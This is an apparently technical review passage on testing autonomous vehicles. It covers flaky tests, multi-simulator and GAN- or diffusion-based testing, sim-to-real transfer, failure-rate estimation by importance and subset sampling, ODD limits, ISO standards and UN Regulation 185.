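Taking the majority result of repeated runs can also hide a serious fault. A car that hits a pedestrian in one run out of ten has such a fault if the variation comes from its own software or from timing that could also vary in a real vehicle. In that case the tester should estimate the failure rate. Estimating a rate of 10% to within five percentage points takes about 138 runs, or 11.5 hours at five minutes each. If the collision comes from a simulator bug, as the unexplained swerve into the building probably did, the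 rate doesn't measure the vehicle's reliability.

Few testers can do this for every test. They could instead repeat just the failures they intend to report, but they would then miss dangerous tests that happened to pass. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise flaky tests from a single run. For three of the setups, the classifiers reached F1 scores of 85%, 82% and 96%. A high F1 score means that a classifier finds most of the flaky tests and raises few false alarms. A baseline that ran each test two or more times scored 31%, 21% and 13% lower. This is plausible because two runs of a test with a 10% flip rate give different results only 18% of the time.

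### The same test in two simulators

Repeating a test in one simulator cannot expose an error that the simulator makes every time. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes a study in which Markus Borg and colleagues tested one pedestrian detection system in two simulators, Prescan and Pro-SiVIC. A large set of scenarios led to different safety violations and behaviour in the two simulators. Borg's group concluded that testing in a single simulator might be unreliable.

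Sorokin and colleagues found the same problem in lane keeping. On a 70 m road with three bends, one steering network stayed in its lane in the Udacity simulator but left it in BeamNG and Donkey, a simulator for small self-driving cars. Their method, MultiSim, runs every test in two simulators and gives it four scores:

- the largest distance from the centre of the lane in each simulator, as two separate scores
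- the difference between those two distances
- the distance from the test to similar tests in an archive, which rewards variety.

A genetic algorithm then ranks the tests by Pareto dominance, as NSGA-II does. It favours large deviations, small differences between simulators and new kinds of road. A test counts as a failure in the final results only if the car strays more than 2.2 m in both simulators. Three invented roads illustrate how the first three scores work together.

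| Road | Deviation in BeamNG | Deviation in Donkey | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.8 m | 2.7 m | 0.1 m |
| B | 3.0 m | 0.9 m | 2.1 m |
| C | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 0 m |

Road A produces the kind of failure the tester wants. But B has the largest deviation in BeamNG and C has the smallest difference, so none of the three dominates another. The search can keep all three for a while, even C, on which the car drives well. Agreement therefore guides the search only loosely, and the final rule removes B and C.

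To check the results, Sorokin and colleagues reran each failure five times in the simulator that the search had not used. They counted a failure as valid only if the car left its lane every time. They tested three networks. DAVE-2 processes images with convolutional layers, ViT uses a transformer, and TCP also takes a planned path as input.

The paper's introduction gives an average validity rate of 70% for MultiSim, 65% for an earlier method called digital siblings, and 47% for searches in one simulator. A later summary swaps the last two figures. The introduction is more likely to be right, because the abstract reports a large improvement over single simulators.

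Part of that improvement comes from the final filter. MultiSim reports only failures that have occurred in two simulators, so each needs to recur in just one more, while a failure from a single simulator has to recur in two. The digital siblings method searches separately in each simulator, reruns the tests in the other one and combines the results at the end. If its rate is indeed 65%, most of the gain comes from comparing simulators, and only five percentage points come from doing so during the search rather than afterwards.

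A higher validity rate also doesn't always mean more valid failures. For DAVE-2, searches that used BeamNG and Donkey together found an average of 23 valid failures, which was not significantly different from the number found with any single simulator. Using both mainly reduced the number of false reports. However, these searches took 40% of the search time to find their first valid failure, compared with 22% to 26% for single simulators, partly because every test ran twice.

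The best pair of simulators depends on the network. Failures that occurred in both BeamNG and Donkey were valid 99% of the time for DAVE-2 and 98% for ViT, but only about 26% for TCP. For TCP, the best pair was BeamNG and Udacity, at 80%. A tester with only two simulators cannot tell how often the failures they agree on are valid.

### Failures that an ensemble discards

A disagreement can mean that one simulator is right and the other wrong. In BeamNG, DAVE-2 sometimes moved into the left lane on a short stretch before a left turn, while the car in Donkey stayed in its lane. Sorokin and colleagues did not establish why. BeamNG models vehicles as flexible bodies, while Donkey treats them as rigid, so a failure that depends on how a car's body and wheels deform might occur only in BeamNG. An ensemble would discard such a failure even if it also occurred on real roads.

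Requiring five failures in five runs discards more, because a road on which the car fails 80% of the time has only a 33% chance of meeting that requirement. In safety testing, a failure that happens four times out of five is almost as important as one that happens every time.

Sorokin and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict disagreements so that the search could skip those tests. This increased the average number of valid failures from 4.1 to 8.3 for TCP but hardly changed it for the other two networks. The classifier mostly predicted disagreement near the boundary between roads the car handled and roads it did not. DeepJanus searches for this boundary, and a tester needs to find it to set an ODD limit. Skipping these tests therefore makes the list of failures more reliable but the position of the limit less certain.

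Agreement can also be misleading if simulators have the same faults. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity engine and rigid-body physics, and in the experiments every simulator showed an asphalt road on green grass in sunny weather. The results therefore do not show whether the simulators would agree in fog or rain. SimFusion had a simpler task because it treated its more detailed simulator as correct. MultiSim does not make that assumption, but it also has no real road to compare its results with.

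### From a simulator to a physical car

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella found that component-level and system-level test results agreed less often on a physical radio-controlled car than in simulation, so a tester who had checked the component-level test only in simulation would have trusted it too much.

The same researchers also compared a small physical car with its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and its track. Although the copy was close, only some test results carried over. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) also cites evidence that simulated and real tests can lead to different conclusions about a system's reliability.

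Small cars let researchers repeat failures without danger, but they leave out much of what matters for a full-size vehicle. The radio-controlled tests, for example, involved no traffic. The results apply to cameras and steering but give little information about braking on wet asphalt or seeing a pedestrian through heavy rain.

A tester with access to a physical vehicle can estimate how well results transfer by repeating a random sample of the simulated tests. If 14 of 20 simulated failures recur on a test track, the estimated transfer rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. The sample should also include tests that passed in the simulator, since the simulator could have missed a danger in those. If 59 randomly chosen passes all pass again on the track, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such passes would fail there.

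### Making simulated images more realistic

Attaoui and colleagues tried to reduce the gap in appearance with a tool called DESIGNATE. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks that train against each other. One produces images, and the other tries to distinguish them from real photographs. DESIGNATE tests segmentation networks in five steps:

1. The search algorithm chooses a position and direction for the car in AirSim, an open-source simulator.
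2. AirSim produces a map that gives the correct class of every pixel.
3. A GAN called Pix2PixHD turns this map into a realistic picture of a European street. It learned to do so from the Cityscapes photographs and their maps.
4. The network under test, DeepLabV3, segments the picture, and DESIGNATE compares the result with AirSim's map.
5. NSGA-II, with an added archive, favours pictures on which the network does badly and that differ from earlier ones.

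The accuracy score is the intersection over union for cars. It divides the number of pixels that the network correctly marks as car by the number marked as car in the network's output, the correct map or both. Suppose a car covers 1,000 pixels and the network marks 900, of which 800 are correct. The network has wrongly marked 100 pixels and missed 200, so the score is 800 / (800 + 100 + 200) = 0.73. DESIGNATE compares pictures using features from another trained network, because a slight turn of the car changes almost every pixel without changing the scene.

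Each search generated 1,200 pictures, and the researchers repeated it ten times. The median score was 0.77 on the pictures that DESIGNATE kept, compared with 0.85 on pictures from random positions and 0.84 in a search that used AirSim's own images. A version that ignored variety scored 0.67, but its pictures were more alike. DeepJanus scored 0.74 on simulator images, but mostly with distant cars only a few pixels in size, which hardly matter for driving.

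Attaoui and colleagues also tested a network that recognises soil, bedrock, sand and rocks on Mars. Here the search without a GAN found much lower scores, with a median of 0.32 compared with 0.49 for DESIGNATE. They attribute this to their basic Mars simulator, which produces unrealistic images that the network often gets wrong. Comparing the two searches only by how many low scores they found would therefore have favoured the one with less realistic images.

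Retraining gives better evidence because its effect can be measured on real images. The researchers added up to 900 generated images to the original training data and retrained each network. The table gives the scores on real images, for the car class in street scenes and averaged over all classes for Mars.

| Added images | Streets, median | Streets, average | Mars, median | Mars, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
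| No retraining | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| None, but longer training | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Random positions, with GAN | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Search, without GAN | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| DESIGNATE | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Training on DESIGNATE's images improved the networks most in both tasks, more than using the search or the GAN alone. Attaoui and colleagues take this as a sign that the images are realistic. But AirSim's plain images also raised the average for streets, from 0.71 to 0.76, so unrealistic images can improve a network too. The results show that DESIGNATE's images are useful for training, but not that each failure they cause is real.

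### Errors that the GAN adds

The GAN may draw an empty street where the map has a car. The segmentation network then correctly finds no car and scores 0. Attaoui and colleagues observed that distant cars tend to disappear this way, because the training photographs contain no cars that small.

To filter out such mistakes, DESIGNATE also runs the network on AirSim's own image and discards the realistic picture if the score drops by more than 0.1. Suppose the network scores 0.85 on the simulator image and 0.30 on the GAN's version. The GAN may have left out the car, or the network may have missed a car that is clearly visible in the realistic picture. The tester added the GAN to find failures of the second kind, but the filter discards the picture in either case.

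The filter may also miss some of the GAN's mistakes. The network scored 0 on a quarter of the pictures that DESIGNATE kept for the street task. Under the filter's rule, it must have scored at most 0.1 on the simulator versions too. Yet the search on plain AirSim images looked directly for low scores, and only about 5% of its images scored below 0.21. Either that search missed many bad positions, or the filter did not work as described. Having people look at a sample of the zero-score pictures, as Riccio and Tonella did with their images, would help settle this.

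A GAN trained on Cityscapes also cannot produce convincing snow or a dark road, because the dataset consists of daytime scenes without severe weather. The street search varied only the car's position and direction. DESIGNATE therefore makes known conditions look more realistic but does not add new ones to the test.

### Adding conditions with diffusion models

In 2025, Luciano Baresi and colleagues used diffusion models to create driving conditions that a simulator does not offer. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it creates a picture by starting with noise and removing it in steps, often guided by a text such as "a road in heavy snow". It can also edit an existing image while keeping parts of it unchanged. Editing every camera image before the driving network receives it lets the car drive through the new conditions in a system-level test.

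This lets a tester try conditions from the ODD without building them into a simulator, but the model can also alter parts of the scene other than the weather. It might cover a lane marking, move the edge of the road or add a car that is not in the simulation. The simulator would then record a failure even though the driving network responded correctly to the altered image. Consecutive images can also be inconsistent. If snow lies on the left side of the road in one image and on the right in the next, the network's steering may become unstable for a reason that would never arise in real snow.

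Baresi and colleagues check the images by segmenting them and comparing the result with the simulated scene. If the road has moved, the program rejects the image. This check depends on another network, which may fail in snow or fog. It could then reject correct images in those conditions, and the remaining tests would be easier than the tester intended.

A written instruction to a diffusion model also has no physical scale, unlike a simulator's fog setting. "Dense fog" might look like 50 m of visibility in one picture and 200 m in another. The tests can therefore show that a network has trouble with fog, but not the visibility at which the trouble begins.

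### Effects on a ranking of factors

Errors in how a simulator models conditions such as fog can do more harm to a sensitivity analysis than to a search. A tester can check a single failure found by a search by repeating it on a track. But a sensitivity index combines thousands of runs, and the tester can't tell from any one of them that the simulator modelled fog incorrectly in all of them.

Suppose dense fog reduces the distance at which a real detector first finds a pedestrian by 30 m, and low sun reduces it by 20 m. Suppose also that the effects are additive and that each condition occurs independently in half of the tests. The first-order indices are then 900 / 1,300 = 0.69 for fog and 0.31 for low sun. If the simulator renders the fog too thin, so that it reduces the distance by only 15 m, the indices become 0.36 for fog and 0.64 for low sun. An engineer using these results would work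 on low sun first, although fog affects the real detector more.

A generator can also make a network seem more sensitive to a condition than it is. Attaoui and colleagues compared DESIGNATE with TACTIC, a tool that uses a GAN to change the weather in real photographs. The network's average score for cars was 78% in sunshine, 80% at night and 80% in snow at night, but only 10% in rain and 10% in snow by day. The rain and daytime snow pictures contained no visible cars, so the low scores don't measure the network's sensitivity to weather.

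If all five conditions are equally common and scores within each have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, weather has a first-order index of 0.92 with the two faulty conditions and 0.01 without them. The lower index doesn't show that rain is harmless, because the analysis no longer includes any rain.

Flaky runs also distort the indices. In the two-table scheme for total indices, a test and its partner differ in one factor, but each run also varies randomly. If this random variation makes up 20% of the variance in the result, even a factor with no effect gets a total index of about 0.2. Its first-order index is close to 0, so the tester might conclude that the factor matters through interactions. Running some tests twice reveals the mistake. Half the average squared difference between the paired results estimates the random variance, which the tester can subtract before calculating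 the indices.

Barbedienne and colleagues note that a simulation model can be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another, and that acceptable errors in its parts can add up to an unacceptable error overall. They recommend keeping every input within the range for which engineers have validated the model. For example, if engineers compared a camera model with real photographs only in fog with a visibility of 200 m or more, an analysis that goes down to 50 m partly measures the camera model's errors. Standard sensitivity methods don't reveal this, because they vary the fog setting but not the model that draws the fog.

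A tester with two simulators can include the choice of simulator as a factor. Suppose the two simulators from the fog example agree in clear air and on the effect of the sun, but fog reduces the detection distance by 30 m in one and 15 m in the other. If each runs half of the tests, the choice of simulator has a total index of 0.11. Half of this is an interaction with fog, and there is no interaction with the sun, so the tester knows that the simulated fog needs checking. To find out which simulator is closer to reality, the tester can run the detector on photographs taken in real fog with a measured optical range, and compare how quickly its performance falls as the fog thickens with the results from each simulator.

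## From test results to operating limits and safety claims

Once a tester has confirmed that a failure is real, the developer can exclude the failing conditions from the ODD, make the vehicle check for them while driving, retrain the network, or include the failure in the hazard analysis. The hazard analysis and any claim that the vehicle is safe enough to sell both require an estimate of how often the failure will occur in use, which a search does not provide.

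### Responding to a failure

Suppose a detector misses pedestrians when visibility is below 100 m and the sun is less than 10° above the horizon. The manufacturer can remove this combination from the ODD, but the vehicle then has to recognise it. It can calculate the sun's elevation from the time and its position, but has to estimate visibility from its sensors. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 20 m, the vehicle will keep driving almost half the time when the true visibility is just below the limit. Requiring an estimate of at least 140 m reduces this to about 2%, but also stops the vehicle in many conditions that it could handle.

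A runtime check can also look for signs of trouble in the camera images or the network's outputs, without identifying a particular condition. False alarms are the main problem. If a check runs ten times a second and gives one false alarm in 10,000 runs, there will be a false alarm about every 17 minutes. The developer can require several alarms in a row before the system reacts, but at 50 km/h the vehicle travels almost 14 m during each second of delay.

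Retraining can remove the weakness itself, and both SEDE and DESIGNATE improved networks on real images this way. The retrained network needs a new search, because the old failures are a sample of the old network's errors. Suppose the old network fails on 5% of inputs, the new one fails on an unrelated 5%, and the tester replays 200 old failures. About 190 will pass, so the failure rate seems to have fallen from 100% to 5%, although the new network is no better than the old one.

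Replaying old failures is still a useful first check, since retraining has not worked if most of them recur. The new search should cover the whole search space, including conditions the old network handled well. Its surrogate model also needs new simulations, because otherwise it will predict the old network's failures.

In a hazard analysis, engineers list the ways a vehicle could cause harm and decide how to prevent or limit each one. ISO 21448 is the international standard for hazards that arise without any part breaking down. Under this standard, a condition such as fog with low sun is a triggering condition if it turns a weakness in the system into hazardous behaviour, according to Birkemeyer and Schaefer in *Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*.

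The engineers then check whether another part of the vehicle compensates. Suppose the camera misses 20% of pedestrians in these conditions and the lidar misses 5%. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian 1% of the time. But fog affects both sensors, so the rate could be as high as 5%. System-level tests in fog can estimate the actual rate.

### Why a failure count is not a failure rate

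If a search finds 400 failures, they may all lie in one small region. In the valet parking test, the share of runs that failed was about six times as high with NSGA-II as with the grid. Even the grid's share would equal the failure rate in use only if every combination of speeds and start times were equally common in real car parks.

To estimate a failure rate directly, the tester can draw runs at random from the conditions of expected use. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this probability falls to 5% at p ≈ ln 20 / n, or about 3/n. Higher failure rates make a clean result even less likely, so if all n runs pass, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

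| Runs, all passing | Failure rate below | Time at 5 min per run |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 days |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 29 years |

One failure in n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. Strictly, the count restarts after every software update, because the earlier runs tested a different system. If the simulator produces fewer failures than real driving would, the bound applies only to simulated driving.

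A search that finds no failures does not support such a bound, because it chooses each run based on earlier ones. Suppose a search starts with 100 random runs from expected use and then makes 2,900 variations of the closest near miss, all of which pass. The first 100 runs support a bound of 3%, but the other 2,900 do not lower it to 0.1% because they all come from one small part of the search space.

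If a search algorithm quickly finds failures in versions of the software with deliberate faults, engineers have a reason to trust it when it finds none in the real version. But they cannot derive a failure rate from that result.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Ordinary searches often find failures that would almost never happen on a road. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for an aircraft collision avoidance system, and Kochenderfer's group later applied it to cars approaching pedestrians.

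The tester treats everything outside the system's control, such as sensor errors and a pedestrian's changes of speed, as random disturbances x₁, …, x_T with known probabilities. If the disturbances are independent, the algorithm solves this problem:

maximise Σ log p(xₜ), subject to the run ending in a failure

Adding the logarithms of the probabilities ranks sequences in the same order as multiplying the probabilities. A common way to solve the problem is reinforcement learning, with log p(xₜ) as the reward at each step. A run that ends without a failure gets a large penalty, which increases with how far the run was from a failure.

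Suppose a car measures its distance to a pedestrian four times, with normally distributed errors. An error of z standard deviations adds −z²/2 to the sum, apart from a constant. The car hits the pedestrian after either a single error of 4 standard deviations, which scores −8, or four errors of 1.5 standard deviations in the same direction, which score 4 × (−1.125) = −4.5. The second sequence has e³·⁵ ≈ 33 times the probability density of the first, so the algorithm ranks it higher.

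This ranking depends on the assumed probabilities. If a real sensor's errors persist from one measurement to the next, four errors in the same direction are more likely than calculated. The most likely failure may also account for only a small part of the total risk. A sequence with a probability of 1 in 10,000 ranks first even if 50 others have a probability of 1 in 100,000 each and are together five times as likely.

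### Reweighting by exposure

Importance sampling, which tests dangerous conditions more often and corrects for this with weights, estimates the total failure rate:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it passes, p(xᵢ) is how often its conditions occur in use, and q(xᵢ) is how often the tester draws them.

Suppose 1% of encounters with pedestrians happen in fog. A tester runs 500 tests in fog and 500 in clear air, and gets 50 failures in fog and none in clear air. The raw failure rate is 5%. Each fog run has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated failure rate in use is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.1%. If the true failure rate in clear air is zero, a plain random sample would need more than 50,000 runs to give an equally precise estimate.

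This estimate is fragile because each clear-air run has a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. A single failure in clear air would triple the estimated failure rate to 0.3%. By the 3/n rule, 500 clear-air runs without a failure only show that the failure rate in clear air is below 0.6%. The overall rate could therefore be about 0.7%, even if the estimate for fog is exact.

The estimate also changes with the assumed exposure. If fog occurs in 3% of encounters instead of 1%, the same 50 failures give a rate of 0.3%. Testers who publish such a rate should also publish the assumed distribution of conditions.

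Subset sampling, also called subset simulation, estimates the probability of rare failures in stages. Suppose a car comes within 4 m of another vehicle in 10% of random runs. Of those runs, 10% come within 2 m, and 10% of these end in a collision. The collision rate is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%, and the tester never has to estimate a probability below 10% directly.

One paper in the industry review by Song and colleagues combines this method with a distribution of car-following scenarios learned from real traffic. The practitioners were already using similar techniques but reported difficulty with scenarios that have many factors.

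### Conditions that people do not name

These estimates use conditions that people can name and count, such as fog. In their position paper *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) warn that a neural network may be sensitive to something else. A network receives arrays of numbers, so a scene that looks ordinary to a person may be difficult for the network, and fog or rain may not cause the difficulty people expect.

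Ryan and McDermid give the example of street art on a building that the detector YOLOv5 classified as a bus. In the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an automated test car repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and lost track of her path each time. Ryan and McDermid argue that a more detailed ODD and more tests of unusual cases would close only some of these gaps and could give engineers false confidence.

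They propose using the human-defined ODD to design the network, then examining the network to find out where it actually works. Engineers would look for ways to handle each gap elsewhere in the system, and would retrain only if the risk is severe and no other measure deals with it more effectively. Retraining can change the network's actual operating domain, so engineers would then have to repeat part of the safety analysis.

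The paper contains no experiment, and Ryan and McDermid are unsure whether the approach is feasible. But their concern has some support from industry. Practitioners told Song and colleagues that the colour of a pedestrian's clothes can make a system miss part or all of the person, for example when the clothes blend into the background.

There are still good reasons to define an ODD in terms people understand. A manufacturer can stop a vehicle from driving in fog, but cannot exclude pedestrians in grey coats. Drivers and regulators can check a limit on rain or speed, while a limit on a network's internal values would mean nothing to them and might change with every retraining. Weather services also record how often fog occurs, and testers need those frequencies for importance sampling.

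A tester can partly allow for sensitivities to factors the ODD does not name by randomly varying clothing, backgrounds and other details within each set of ODD conditions. The failure rate for "fog, low sun" then includes the effect of grey coats, if the simulator includes them about as often as they occur in reality. If the failures within one set of conditions have something in common, the tester has a new factor to investigate.

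### What the ISO standards ask for

According to Birkemeyer and Schaefer, ISO 21448 requires a set of test scenarios to sufficiently cover the scenarios that could occur in the ODD and to help minimise the set of hazardous scenarios. The second requirement means finding situations in which the vehicle behaves dangerously, so that developers can remove the cause. The standard does not specify how to choose the test scenarios or how much coverage is sufficient.

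Birkemeyer and Schaefer reviewed 150 articles on generating scenarios and found no method that both covers the operational design domain (ODD) and finds hazards. Combinatorial testing covers the ODD but ignores the system's behaviour, whereas search uses that behaviour to find hazards but does not aim for coverage.

In *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*, Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues therefore combined the two ideas. Their method uses a covering array to combine choices, such as vehicle type, with bands of continuous factors, such as speed. It then draws an exact value from each selected band. They tested it on an adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead, and counted how many of 50 deliberately faulty versions each set of tests exposed. With 80 scenarios covering all pairs, random values within the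 bands exposed significantly more faults than one fixed value per band.

They also tried a simple form of feedback. If no object entered the sensor's view within the first ten seconds, the program drew new values, up to 50 times. This exposed more faults. However, artificial faults in a cruise control program may have little in common with the weaknesses of a neural network.

Two other ISO documents cover related topics. ISO 34502, from 2022, describes a scenario-based process for evaluating automated driving on motorways and similar roads. It considers dangers from other traffic, perception and vehicle control. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, deals with the safety of AI components in road vehicles, including their training and test data.

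### The UN regulation

A United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a waiting time of about one month, but the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, allows six months for objections. The regulation will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object.

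The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe a regulation that relies more on manufacturers' processes and a safety case (a structured argument with evidence) than on fixed tests with pass marks. Manufacturers will have to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They will also need an audited safety management system, credible simulation tools and continuous monitoring of vehicles in use.

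Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* describes the regulation's coverage requirements. The safety case must explain how the manufacturer selects scenarios and state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". The scenarios must include conditions at and beyond the ODD's boundaries. Assessors will judge the combined coverage of simulation, track tests and road tests.

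Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, claims that miles driven are not evidence. This goes too far, since road tests are part of the combined evidence. The passages it quotes let the manufacturer choose the metric, and that choice matters. For ten factors with four values each, about 30 tests can cover every pair of values, and a manufacturer could then report 100% coverage. But even 30 random runs without a failure would only show that the failure rate is below about 10%.

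An assessor will also run some tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed an explanation of how to choose these tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The choice would depend on the driving feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case, and the assessor could use simulation. A few such tests can expose a false claim but cannot establish a low failure rate. If an assessor drew 20 tests at random and all passed, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

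Governments are already discussing changes. In working papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the United Kingdom pointed out in September that some requirements have no rule for assessing them. In October, Japan proposed a review of how the regulation should treat end-to-end systems, because it is hard to reproduce their behaviour, find the cause of an accident or see how they reach a decision. The European Union's separate approval rules for fully automated vehicles include criteria for judging whether a safety concept covers the relevant traffic scenarios and for assessing simulation results.

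### What practitioners thought of the methods

Song and colleagues' review from May 2026 gives some idea of how developers see these methods. In a workshop, system architects, engineers and testers from a single company judged summaries of the reviewed papers, so their comments are first impressions. The review does not name the company, but two of its four authors work at Volvo Cars.

They generally preferred methods that use real traffic data or place realistic limits on the scenarios. They considered one method highly valuable because it calculates the hardest situation a vehicle could still handle, given its braking and acceleration. Differences between systems are clearest near such limits, for instance where emergency braking would prevent a collision but any other response would not. Another method they found highly useful is a genetic algorithm that temporarily fixes the less important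 factors and searches over the others. This resembles screening, except that a fixed factor can vary again later.

The practitioners doubted that changes to individual pixels represent anything a real camera would record. They liked a method that generates multi-camera videos of dangerous scenes, but thought connecting its many parts to their own tools would take too much work. Several papers also left the practitioners unsure which factors the researchers had varied and how they had checked the simulation's quality.

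Five practitioners had earlier rated the company's open questions from 1 to 5. The question of how to check that a simulation is credible scored 4.2, just behind the two top-rated questions, which were about end-to-end systems. The questions of how to ensure sufficient coverage of the ODD and rare events, and which coverage metrics define "enough testing", each scored only 2.8.

Only one of the 17 papers addressed whether testing is complete. Its method finds real examples of manoeuvres such as lane changes, learns how their parameters vary together, and generates plausible variations. The practitioners considered this highly relevant, but they still did not know what coverage target to set or how much coverage they could achieve. Song and colleagues also list two unresolved questions, how to measure coverage meaningfully and how such a measure relates to safety.
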